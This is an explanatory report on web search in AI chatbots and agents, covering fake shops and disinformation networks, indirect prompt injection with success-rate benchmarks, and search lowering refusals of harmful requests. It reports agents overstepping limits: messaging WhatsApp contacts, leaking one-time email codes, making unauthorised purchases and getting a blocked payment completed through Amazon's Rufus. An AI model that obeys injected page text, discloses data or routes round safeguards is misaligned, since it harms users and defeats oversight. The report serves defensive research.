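Podqi wrote the questions itself and included streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy, so its rates don't apply to shopping questions in general. It also tested only chatbots, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary search engine would have done better. Many of the fake shops may have been built to attract anyone who searches the web, not chatbots in particular.

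Infobae also describes a larger test from July, in which the firm Searchable asked the same three chatbots more than 72,000 questions about British retailers. About one in 15 answers that included web addresses pointed to a dead link, a copy or a different business. Perplexity again did worst (10%), but this time ChatGPT (4%) did slightly better than Gemini (5%). Perplexity's last place therefore looks more reliable than the order of the other two.

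A gap can also open when a reliable page disappears. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and its new owner, Next, did not keep a separate website for the brand. People kept searching for it, and ChatGPT sent some of them to cloned shops that took payments and delivered nothing. OpenAI responded by removing the sites from its search index, which suggests that the false information came from retrieval rather than from the model's weights. According to TechSpot's *PSA*, a member of the scam-checking service Ask Silver suggested instead that someone might have "poisoned" the language model behind ChatGPT.

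### State-linked networks

Governments have the money to fill such gaps on purpose. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, drawing on reporting by the Guardian, describes a website that posed as an American think tank. In nine days it published about a hundred unsigned "reports" totaling more than half a million words. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm created the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. This is good evidence that someone tried to influence chatbots, but it doesn't show how often their answers changed.

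The best-known dispute is about why chatbots repeat false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found them doing so in its audits. One interpretation is that Pravda publishes so many articles that they appear in search results. Other researchers attribute the same answers to a lack of reliable pages. If only Pravda has written about an invented event, a search for that event will return Pravda's pages, however much the network publishes on other subjects.

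If chatbots repeat a network's claims mainly because it publishes so many pages, they should do so even where good reporting exists. If the main cause is a lack of reliable coverage, the errors should cluster around claims that no reliable outlet has covered, and should become rarer once someone publishes a rebuttal. An audit that takes its questions from a network's false claims will include many that no reliable outlet has covered. Its error rate may be correct for those questions but far too high for questions about the news in general.

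NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reported on a joint test with NewsGuard. The test used 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR concluded that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". This is evidence that state propaganda doesn't now reliably control chatbots' answers, but it doesn't establish why chatbots sometimes fail.

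Both explanations can be partly right, since a network that publishes on everything will eventually be the only source on something. Blocking the network helps in either case, but if the chatbot has nothing reliable to cite, someone also needs to write the missing page, or the chatbot needs to tell users that it can't confirm the story.

### Which defence stops which attack

No single defence covers all of these cases:

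| Defence | Helps against | Fails against |
|---|---|---|
| Giving some sources more weight | A stranger's blog or comment | A fake that poses as the official site |
| Requiring independent sources to agree | One false page | Several sites with one hidden owner |
| Having a model rank or screen the text | Irrelevant or clumsy text | Fluent text on the right topic |
| Google's spam rules | Sites that depend on Google for visitors | Throwaway sites, comments on large platforms |

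A test by Ahrefs, which sells search optimisation tools, gives some support to source weighting. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes how the company made a website for an invented brand, Xarumei, and asked several chatbots 56 questions about it. The company later added an official FAQ and three fake sources that contradicted one another. ChatGPT cited the official FAQ in 84% of its answers, according to PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search*.

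A preference for official pages helps only if the system can tell which pages are official. In Podqi's test, Perplexity called the wrong site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and the best place to find authentic goods, so giving official sites more weight would have made that answer worse.

Claude also avoided the false claims about Xarumei, but it never opened the brand's website and maintained that the brand did not exist. A critic quoted by PPC Land argued that this could equally count as a failure. Claude may also have done well in the hot-dog test because it didn't read the false page.

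A blunt way to weight sources is to ignore user-written sites. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them for Co-STORM, which stops any attack through those sites. The average score that a language model gave the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers still believe the reports lost something, because such scores mostly reflect how well a text is written, not whether it contains first-hand experience. Someone trying to get out of a contract, for example, may learn more from a forum than from the company.

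Requiring sources to agree would have stopped Germain, whose claim appeared on one site. Suppose a system accepts a claim only if at least two of three sources support it, and each source has a 10% chance of carrying the same falsehood. If the sources are independent, the chance that the system accepts the falsehood is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. If one person controls all three, the chance is still 10%. A system that merely counts pages would be even easier to fool, because the five texts in PoisonedRAG all agreed. The rule would also block true claims that have only one source. If only the county has published the result of Millbrook's election, a system that requires a second source can't name the mayor. How well the rule would work in a real chatbot is unknown.

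Having a model rank the results offers limited protection, because most rankers judge whether a text is relevant, not whether it is true. OmniThink, which keeps only the passages most similar to its topic, repeated the planted names less often than the other two agents, but still did so in more than a third of the reports for which it had retrieved them. Rankers based on language models can also be attacked. Marketplace cites a study for the International Conference on Machine Learning about fooling such retrieval systems without knowing what the user will ask.

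A simpler filter removes text with high perplexity, since some older attacks relied on strings of nonsense. It backfires on planted recommendations, which a language model has usually written. In a test on 300 altered and 300 genuine snippets, the altered ones were more fluent, so the filter would have removed real people's comments first. Given a random pair of one altered and one genuine snippet, a detector that looked for unusual fluency would have picked the altered one only about two times in three. A language model could instead check every snippet for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this would add 33% to 61% to an agent's model calls, or 7% to 11% if it checked only user-written pages. They didn't measure how many planted texts it would catch.

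Google changed its spam rules after the BBC's story. According to 24tv.ua's *AI-чатботи легко обманути*, attempts to manipulate AI answers now break the rules, and Google may demote the offending site or remove it from its results. Researchers still managed to plant other invented facts afterwards. These penalties should deter a business that depends on its ranking, but a fraudster can abandon one web address and register another. They are also of little use against a Reddit comment, because Google can hardly remove Reddit to punish one user.

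That leaves much of the work to the platforms. Reddit told reporters that it has long fought spam and coordinated campaigns and may ask the owners of suspicious accounts to prove they are human (Antipov, 2026, *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?*). But a moderator can spot a long advertisement more easily than a dozen words at the end of an ordinary comment, and a person who posts those words by hand would pass the check.

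## Instructions hidden in pages, and private data leaked through searches

In the examples of the invented hot-dog champion and the fake shops, false claims changed the answers. A page can also contain an instruction, and a model that reads it may act as if the user had given it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker leaves text where the model will read it, rather than typing it into the chat as a user with a harmful request would.

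### Text to read and text to obey

An ordinary database program keeps commands apart from data. If someone registers under a name that looks like a command, a well-written program stores it as a name and never runs it. A language model has no such separation. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved page all arrive as tokens in one context window, and the model calculates each new token from all of them:

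p(next token | developer's instructions, user's question, page)

Developers mark where each part of the input begins, and training makes the model give more weight to the developer and the user than to the page. But no rule in the software enforces this learned tendency. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

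The model also can't ignore every instruction on a page. Someone who asks how to register for a postal vote in Millbrook needs to know that the county requires form MB-417 by Friday, and may want the model to fill it in. Whether the model should act on an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and the model can't tell either from the wording alone.

Suppose the town library uses tiny print on its opening-hours page to ask AI assistants to mention Saturday's cake sale. When a user asks when the library closes, the assistant gives the closing time and then recommends the cake sale. This does no harm, but the library has changed what someone else's assistant does, through a page the assistant opened only to look up a time. An assistant that can also send email or spend money might follow a harmful instruction just as readily.

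Greshake and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave an early account of the problem. In one experiment with a simulated search engine running on GPT-4, they hid an instruction in the middle of a Wikipedia article and linked a second instruction to a particular search query, so the attack unfolded in stages. In March 2023, the programmer Simon Willison drew attention to a demonstration on a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could see the websites open in the user's browser if the user gave permission. Hidden text on one of those sites made Bing Chat try to trick the user into revealing personal information.

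*BrowseSafe++* (2026) contains 32,187 pages with real injected instructions, which appeared on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026, each paired with the same page without the injection. The collection doesn't measure what share of all pages contain such instructions. According to ilSoftware.it's *Browser AI sotto attacco*, Google found 32% more malicious content in public web archives in February 2026 than in November 2025, and some early large-scale attacks only tried to get advertisements past automated checks.

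### How often attacks succeed

A success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's figures for a model from late 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded in 33.6% of cases with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those figures would be 38% and 99%. The real figures are lower probably because some scenarios are easy to attack while others resist nearly every attack.

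Attack success rates also depend on what counts as a success. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) points out that one test for web agents, WASP, distinguishes an agent that starts to follow an injected instruction from one that completes the attacker's goal. A public competition described by Dziemian and colleagues (2026) in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* set a stricter standard, requiring the agent to carry out a harmful action and also meet conditions for concealing it. The 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, about 3%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. Participants could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't.

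Gray Swan turned the best attacks from its competitions into a benchmark that covers coding, the use of software tools, and operating a computer through its screen. The table shows the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts:

| | July 2026 (1,130 attacks) | September 2026 (about 1,800 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not tested | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 8.5% |
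| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not tested | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

The July figures come from Anthropic's report on Opus 5. The September figures for the Claude and Gemini models come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, and those for the GPT models from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Opus 5 and Sol both did worse in September, when the set contained more attacks, so each rate depends on the attacks used as well as the model. Opus 5's figure may also have changed because, by September, Anthropic's safety filters were passing some requests to an older model. The comparison between companies is also rough, since OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, while the Claude models ran without protections specific to injection.

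Even the lowest success rate matters when many people use the same assistant. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. If a million agents each read one page containing an equally effective attack, about 1,000 would follow it. An average injection on the web should succeed less often, because Gray Swan chose attacks that work on many models.

In a separate test of web browsing, Anthropic's red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, prepared 129 scenarios for an agent that uses a browser, with ten attempts at each. "Auto mode" is Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards.

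| July 2026, with extended thinking | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts in auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

Mythos 5 is more capable than Sonnet 5 but was far easier to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues likewise found that a model's resistance depended more on its family and training than on its ability.

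The zeros are impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% of scenarios would still produce no successes in 129 about 5% of the time. According to Anthropic's September report, the attacks in its browser test came from testing Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. If that was true in July as well, nobody in this test was looking for weaknesses specific to Opus 5 or its safeguards. On the other hand, Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent always encounters the attack, and on the real web it often won't.

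Outside researchers have found weaknesses in finished products. Since 1995, browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. In early 2026, researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in agents. According to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026), instructions injected into one page could make the agent read data from another site in four of them. The policy doesn't stop this because the agent, like its user, is allowed to view both sites.

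In August 2026, the security firm Zenity reported more than 20 weaknesses in browsers and extensions from five companies, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*. Its researchers asked the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden text on the sign-up page made the agent message all the user's WhatsApp contacts, inviting them to sign up too. Zenity still considered Atlas the best protected of the products it tested. OpenAI received the findings in January and said it had since strengthened the browser. These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible but don't measure how often they succeed.

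### What a search gives away

Otto can look up an address in his notebook without anyone else finding out. Searching a system's own datastore is just as private, but searching the live web sends information to others each time. The search company receives the query, and the owner of a page learns which URL the system requested and when, although the request often comes from the AI company's computers and not the user's.

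A search query can reveal private facts without any attacker. Suppose someone tells an assistant that she has epilepsy, that her employer in Millbrook has just dismissed her, and that she needs a lawyer. A good query includes all three facts because they help find the right kind of lawyer. In a small town, they may also identify her. She might have left out the illness if she had typed the query herself, but the assistant writes it for her, and she may never see it.

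Web addresses can carry information too, since the part after the site's name can hold almost any text. An injected instruction can get the model to put private text from its context window into an address and open it. The attacker then finds that text in the website's records, even if the page is blank. An agent that can only read web pages may therefore still be able to leak data. The risk is greater when the agent can reach private material. ilSoftware.it describes a test by the browser company Brave in which someone asked Perplexity's Comet browser to summarise a page, and white text on a white background led the agent to fetch one-time codes from the user's email.

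OpenAI has measured a related kind of leak in simulated workplace tasks with email, messaging and web browsing. The tasks included ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but OpenAI mentions no attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed data improperly at a rate of 14.1%, and GPT-6 Astra at 4.3%. OpenAI made the tasks difficult on purpose, so these rates overstate how often the models leak data in everyday use. They also don't show how often search queries contain private details.

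Tracing a leak from outside is difficult. In 2025, Willison thought ChatGPT's agent was passing the addresses it opened to the search engines Bing and Yandex. The cause turned out to be a feature of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, and had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

### Training and filters

One defence is to train the model on attacks. OpenAI uses an AI attacker that writes injections, observes how the model responds and tries again. It then trains the model to resist the attacks this finds. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of indirect attacks that succeeded fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra. On Gray Swan's benchmark, it fell only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. Some of this difference arises because Gray Swan's benchmark allows 15 attempts instead of one. OpenAI's test also generates attacks in the same way as its training, so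 it probably overstates how well Astra resists unfamiliar ones.

Filters are a second line of defence. Anthropic uses probes to check incoming text for anything that looks like an injected instruction. In auto mode, it adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions before the agent takes them. If each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 1% would get past both. But an attack that gets past one may well get past the other, so the true figure could be higher.

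The quality of the filters makes a large difference. In an earlier browser test with up to 100 attempts per scenario, Anthropic's original safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved safeguards reduced it to 1.4%. Attackers also adapt. Lang (2026) reports that OpenAI observed early injections to be blunt commands, while a more recent one resembled routine company email, which is harder for a filter to recognise.

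A filter that guards against one risk can also increase another. In Anthropic's September coding test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 9.26% of the time, far more often than on the smaller Sonnet 5. A separate filter, meant to stop users from using the model for hacking, had redirected 95% of the answered requests to the older Opus 4.8, where 9.77% of attacks succeeded. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The probes reduced the overall rate to 2.05%.

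A filter's false alarms make it harder to use the web as a memory. Suppose, for illustration, that one page in 10,000 contains an injection, and a filter catches 99% of these but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless pages. Out of a million pages, it would block 99 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones. A filter for the open web therefore needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. Screening also takes extra computation, which Zhang and colleagues estimated for planted comments.

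### Separating reading from acting

A developer can also limit what a successful injection can do. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email congratulations to Millbrook's new mayor. One model receives only this request and sets the steps in advance: find the mayor's name and address, write the message, and send it. A second model, which has no access to email, reads the county's website and returns only the name and address. An ordinary program checks that the address belongs to the county before passing it on. An instruction on the page can't add another step, because the model that chose the steps never receives the page.

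The second model could still return the wrong name, so this arrangement doesn't protect against false claims. It also makes some useful tasks impossible, such as following a page's instructions for registering to vote, because the page has to influence the steps the assistant takes.

Microsoft uses a weaker and a stronger form of separation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The weaker form, Spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, but still relies on the model to treat that text differently. The stronger form, FIDES, uses information-flow control, in which software labels each piece of data and keeps the label on anything derived from it. A fixed rule can then forbid, for example, sending anything labelled private to an outside address. The rule works however persuasive the injected text is, but only if the labels are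 right and the rule covers every route by which data can leave, including search queries.

Simpler limits help too. A system can open only addresses that come from the user or the search results, not ones the model has composed. It can finish its web research before it opens any private documents, so that it has nothing private to leak, although its searches then can't use those documents. It can also ask the user before it buys or sends anything. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, instructions on when to ask reduced Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and its rate of improper disclosure from 14.1% to 8.8%. For Astra, transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but disclosure stayed about the same, at 4.5%, possibly because a model won't stop to ask if it doesn't notice that it is disclosing something.

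An agent that is blocked from doing something may be able to do it through another agent that doesn't have the same limits. In one of Zenity's experiments, the Atlas agent put a tablet in the shopping cart of a signed-in Amazon account, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from paying. The researchers then had it ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to complete the purchase, and Rufus did.

### Whether developers expect to solve it

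In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to disappear completely and compared it to scams and social engineering, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning that month. The Decoder was more hopeful in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, after Anthropic published its browser results in July 2026. Willison quotes a narrower claim by Boris Cherny of Anthropic that Opus 5 is "very hard to prompt inject successfully".

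The July results are consistent with OpenAI's statement. Attacks succeed much less often than they did, but a low success rate on known attacks doesn't guarantee protection against new ones, and Anthropic itself warns that testing against fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security. As long as a model reads instructions and web pages in the same way, the damage from an attack depends largely on what the system is allowed to do. An assistant with no private documents, no accounts and no way to send messages risks little more than a bad answer or a revealing search query, but it also can't do tasks that need such access, such as filling in form MB-417.

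## How web search affects refusals of harmful requests

Developers train their models to decline requests for help with crimes, weapons or harassment. The refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, measures how well this training works. An attacker can get around the training by hiding instructions in a web page. Several studies found that models also refuse less often after reading ordinary pages that nobody has tampered with.

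Suppose a man asks an assistant how to read his wife's messages without her knowledge. The assistant refuses if it can't search the web, but with search it may first find a charity's page that explains to victims how spying apps work, then summarise it for him as it would any other page.

### The same models with and without search

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave the same harmful requests to five models, each tested without retrieval, with Wikipedia and with web search. They also tried a safety prompt that told the model to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards. The table shows refusal rates on XSTest, a set of unsafe requests on topics such as violence and fraud.

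| | No search | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, safety prompt | Web | Web, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 68% | 84% | 55% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 98% | 86% | 97% | 88% | 87% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 98% | 79% | 83% | 78% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 81% | 87% | 79% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 85% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

All five models refused less often with search. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 96% to 89%, so the share of requests it did not refuse nearly tripled, from 4% to 11%. Qwen's refusal rate fell much further, but the size of the drop depended on the web agent. With a different agent, Qwen still refused 82% of the requests.

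On this test, most of the five models had nearly all of their drop in refusals as soon as they were given any retrieval at all. Two models refused slightly more often with the web than with Wikipedia, although Yu and colleagues describe a decline that continues as access widens from Wikipedia to the web. In a separate experiment with Llama, a single retrieved article caused most of the decline, and repeated searches with ten results each added little.

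The safety prompt raised Qwen's refusal rate with web search by 22 points, did not change Llama's or Mistral's, and lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate with Wikipedia by 9 points.

A model that doesn't refuse may still give a harmless answer, so the researchers had another language model grade the answers from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (harmless). With web search, GPT-4o-mini's average score fell only from 4.93 to 4.73, while Qwen's fell from 4.91 to 4.14. On 250 harmless requests, search did not make Llama's answers worse.

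### Pages that warn against the act

The agents in that study wrote their own queries, so a harmful answer could have come from the query, the page or the way the page reached the model. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) removed some of this uncertainty by choosing the pages themselves. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages on the same topics and rated each page's stance, from arguing against the act to helping with it. They tested eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full help.

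| What the model received with the request | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| A page on an unrelated topic, which the model fetched | 1.72 |
| A page warning against the act, which the model fetched | 2.25 |
| A page helping with the act, which the model fetched | 2.91 |
| Any page on the topic, fetched in response to the request | 2.66 |
| The same pages, pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
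| The same pages, fetched before the user made the request | 2.44 |

Pages that help with a harmful act predictably lead to more harmful answers, but pages warning against the act also raised the average harmfulness score by 25%, from 1.80 to 2.25. Measured from 1, the score for a complete refusal, the increase is more than half, from 0.80 to 1.25. The score rose in seven of the eight models, and in five of them the increase was unlikely to be due to chance.

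In one case, a model refused to rewrite a Wikipedia article to accuse Ukraine of genocide in the Donbas. The researchers then gave it a fact-checking article that refutes the accusation. The model wrote the passage, presented the accusation as fact and added references that weren't in the article.

Nawal and colleagues suggest that a page on the topic makes the model more likely to use harmful knowledge already in its weights. They looked for evidence in two Qwen models. About nine in ten of the three-word sequences in the harmful answers did not occur on the warning page, so the models had not simply copied from it. The researchers also replaced the words that named the harmful topic with neutral ones but kept the warnings. For the model with 7 billion parameters, they measured how likely the answer was to begin like a refusal:

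- 83% without a page
- 18% with the warning page
- 65% with the topic words replaced
- 77% with an unrelated page

The measure is crude, because it counts opening words such as "I", which can also begin a helpful answer. Still, the large recovery after the topic words were changed suggests that a page's topic matters more than whether the page warns against it or helps with it. The comparison between warning pages and helpful ones is less certain, because they also differ in length, source and wording.

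### When the model fetches the page

Pasting the pages into the prompt produced more than three quarters of the increase from 1.80 to 2.66, and having the model fetch them itself added the rest.

The timing of the fetch also affected the score, which averaged 2.44 when the user first asked the model only to fetch a page and made the harmful request in the next message. Nawal and colleagues think a model that has already started work on a request is less likely to refuse it. To test the simpler explanation that a second message gives the model another chance to refuse, they put an unrelated greeting before the ordinary request. In six models, the greeting lowered the score by an average of 0.10, while fetching the page beforehand lowered it by 0.29.

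Fetching beforehand also raised accuracy on trivia questions from 69% to 85%, although each model answered only 94 of them. The method suits an assistant that receives a link or a document from the user. A search agent can't use it in this form, because the agent needs the request to write its query.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusals decline even before a model reads any retrieved text. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, models refused less often when they had tools available, and less often still when the prompt told them to act with the tools. AgentHarm supplies tools that suit each harmful task, so relevance may matter for tools as well as for pages. That could explain why having tools reduced refusals while fetching an unrelated page was harmless.

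Filters outside the model can catch some of these cases. Nawal and colleagues tried Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, at several points:

| What the filter checked | Result |
|---|---|
| The page | Flagged 39% of the pages that help with the act and 19% of those that warn against it |
| The finished answer | Cut harmful answers after a fetch from 46% to 5%, but wrongly flagged 21% to 25% of harmless ones |
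| The user's request | Flagged 97% of the harmful requests and none of 488 trivia questions |

Checking only the request works well when the request is openly harmful, but when the researchers asked for a neutral summary of the same pages, the filter flagged none of the requests. It caught 35% of these cases when it checked the request and the page together.

### Training an agent to search safely

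Filters don't change how the agent itself behaves, and ordinary training can make its behaviour worse. Search-R1, described earlier, rewards an agent only for correct answers. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) trained some agents this way and others with their own method, also called SafeSearch, then gave them harmful requests. The table shows how often a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave harmful answers to three sets of requests. The requests in WildTeaming are disguised, for example as role play, while those in the other two sets are mostly direct.

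| | Red-teaming Resistance | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 16.2% | 14.3% | 81.7% |
| Search agent without further training | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% |
| Search agent trained for correct answers | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% |
| Search agent trained with SafeSearch | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% |

Zhan and colleagues summarise their results as up to twice as many harmful answers with search, and up to three times as many after training for correct answers. One of their other models had a larger relative increase, with its rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT rising almost sixfold, from 1.9% to 11.2%. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters was hardly affected, and its rate on the same set fell from 8.8% to 7.9%.

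Blocking unsafe queries or removing unsafe documents made little difference. On the first set, the trained 7B agent's rate of harmful answers fell from 32.4% to 30.5% when unsafe queries were blocked and to 31.7% when unsafe documents were removed. The agent could still answer from its weights or from pages that looked safe.

SafeSearch instead mixes harmful requests into the training questions. Apart from a small penalty for badly formatted answers, the reward for an attempt at a harmful request is:

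reward = 0.5 · (A + 0.01 · Σ 0.9^(t−1) · vₜ), summed over the searches t

A is −1.5 if the answer is unsafe, and otherwise a helpfulness score from 1 to 4. For each search, vₜ is +1 if the query is safe and −3.5 if it is unsafe, and later queries count slightly less.

An agent that makes one safe search and then gives a safe answer with a helpfulness score of 3 receives a reward of 0.5 × (3 + 0.01) ≈ 1.5. A bare refusal without a search might have a helpfulness score of 1 and earn 0.5, while an unsafe answer without a search loses 0.75. The agent therefore earns the most by declining the harmful part and offering something useful, such as an explanation of the law. The part of the reward that depends on queries is tiny, but removing it raised the rate of harmful answers on the first set from 2.2% to 8.9%.

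After this repair, the 7B agent's accuracy on three sets of factual questions stayed the same or rose slightly. Its safe answers to direct harmful requests also became a little more helpful, but on WildTeaming the average helpfulness of its safe answers fell from 2.88 to 2.16. Some of that drop may come from the scoring method, which counts only safe answers. Only about 13% of the WildTeaming answers were safe before the repair, so the two averages cover very different sets of answers.

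SafeSearch helped a smaller model less. For Qwen with 3 billion parameters, it reduced the share of harmful answers from 88.6% to 48.9% on WildTeaming and to about 15% on the other two sets.

The results probably overstate the method's benefits somewhat. The same language model judged the answers in both training and testing, so the agent may have learned what that model rates highly. The agents also searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which contains much less dangerous detail than the live web. And factual quizzes don't measure whether a safer agent has begun to refuse legitimate questions, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

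### Larger and newer models

Most of these results come from small models, and larger ones usually resist better. Yu and colleagues tested four sizes of Gemma with and without Wikipedia:

| Refusal rate without / with Wikipedia | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 99% / 68% | 99% / 78% | 99% / 87% | 100% / 94% |
| SafeArena (harmful web tasks) | 82% / 24% | 90% / 59% | 92% / 57% | 91% / 70% |

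The gap was 31 points for the smallest model and 6 for the largest on XSTest, and 58 and 21 on SafeArena. Size evidently helps, but even the largest of these models is small by 2026 standards.

Nawal and colleagues also tried warning pages on six models from commercial developers. Excluding copyright requests, the harm score rose by 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini Flash models. Claude had refused all of these requests without a page, so its average score was still close to a complete refusal. Fetching the page beforehand lowered the harm score in five of the six systems but raised it in DeepSeek-V3.

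In all these tests, the researchers gave the models a page, but in practice a model may refuse before it searches. When they let the models decide whether to open a page, o4-mini tried to for 1.4% of the harmful requests, so a page could rarely have affected its response. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to for 27% and Qwen2.5-3B for 85%.

In tests by Yu and colleagues, OpenAI's Operator, a finished product that used a web browser as an agent, refused 79% of the XSTest requests, compared with 97% for a model without tools. Operator could also carry out tasks on websites, so search alone may not explain the difference.

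All these commercial systems date from 2025 or earlier. The 2026 system cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra include prompt-injection results, which measure whether a model follows instructions in a web page against its user's wishes. They don't cover whether a model helps a user with a harmful request after reading an ordinary page. To show how search affects refusals in these newer models, a developer would have to publish refusal rates for the same requests with search on and off.

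The older results suggest that a frontier model would still refuse most openly harmful requests after a search. Filters outside the model should also help, and search doesn't affect the result of a filter that checks only the user's request. Disguised requests are a greater concern because a filter may miss them, and the model may then look up the information needed to answer them.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

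If search leads a model to use dangerous knowledge in its weights, a developer can try to keep that knowledge out by filtering the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a classifier to recover some harmless documents in the final stage of training.

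The researchers tested the models with questions about harmless biology related to dangerous knowledge. When the prompt didn't list the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably drop.

Filtering is especially useful for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can retrain these models to remove safeguards. Earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps of retraining, but the filtered models were still resistant to it after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

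That protection largely disappeared when the models could read the answer. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read, which left the models much like the "cognitive core" Karpathy wants. A model that is good at looking up facts can look up dangerous ones as well as harmless ones.

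Another safeguard, circuit breaking, is further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of text on a dangerous topic. Adding it to filtered models made them less likely to answer correctly, even when the abstract was in their context window. But when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the abstract, all the defences failed. A developer who releases a model's weights can't prevent a user from doing both.

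Filtering training data may prevent some of the harm that Nawal and colleagues found. They checked which harmful requests a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model could fulfil from its weights once its tendency to refuse had been removed. After reading a warning page, the model averaged 4.15 on the harm scale for the requests it could fulfil from its weights and 2.25 for the others. A warning page should therefore do less damage if the model has no dangerous details to recall, but filtering can't help when the page itself supplies them.

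O'Brien and colleagues raise an objection to worrying about search at all: if a model can find dangerous information on the web, so can the person using it. What matters is then how much the model adds, which researchers call uplift:

uplift = P(success with model and search) − P(success with search alone)

If a page states the answer plainly, a model that repeats it provides almost no uplift, and a refusal prevents little harm. This objection is fairly strong for the abstract test, because the researchers designed its questions to be easy for a non-expert who has the abstract. It is weaker when the information is spread over a dozen technical papers, because a model can find the papers, translate them, explain the terms and point out a mistake in the user's plan. None of these studies compared people who had a model with people who had only a search engine, so their refusal rates and harm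 scores don't measure uplift.

The abstract test may also understate the value of filtering, because it gave each model the right text, which a model using live search would have to find first. A model without the right background might not know what to search for, as in the example of the tenant's deposit. It is unclear whether this would stop a determined user, who could suggest search terms or paste in the papers.

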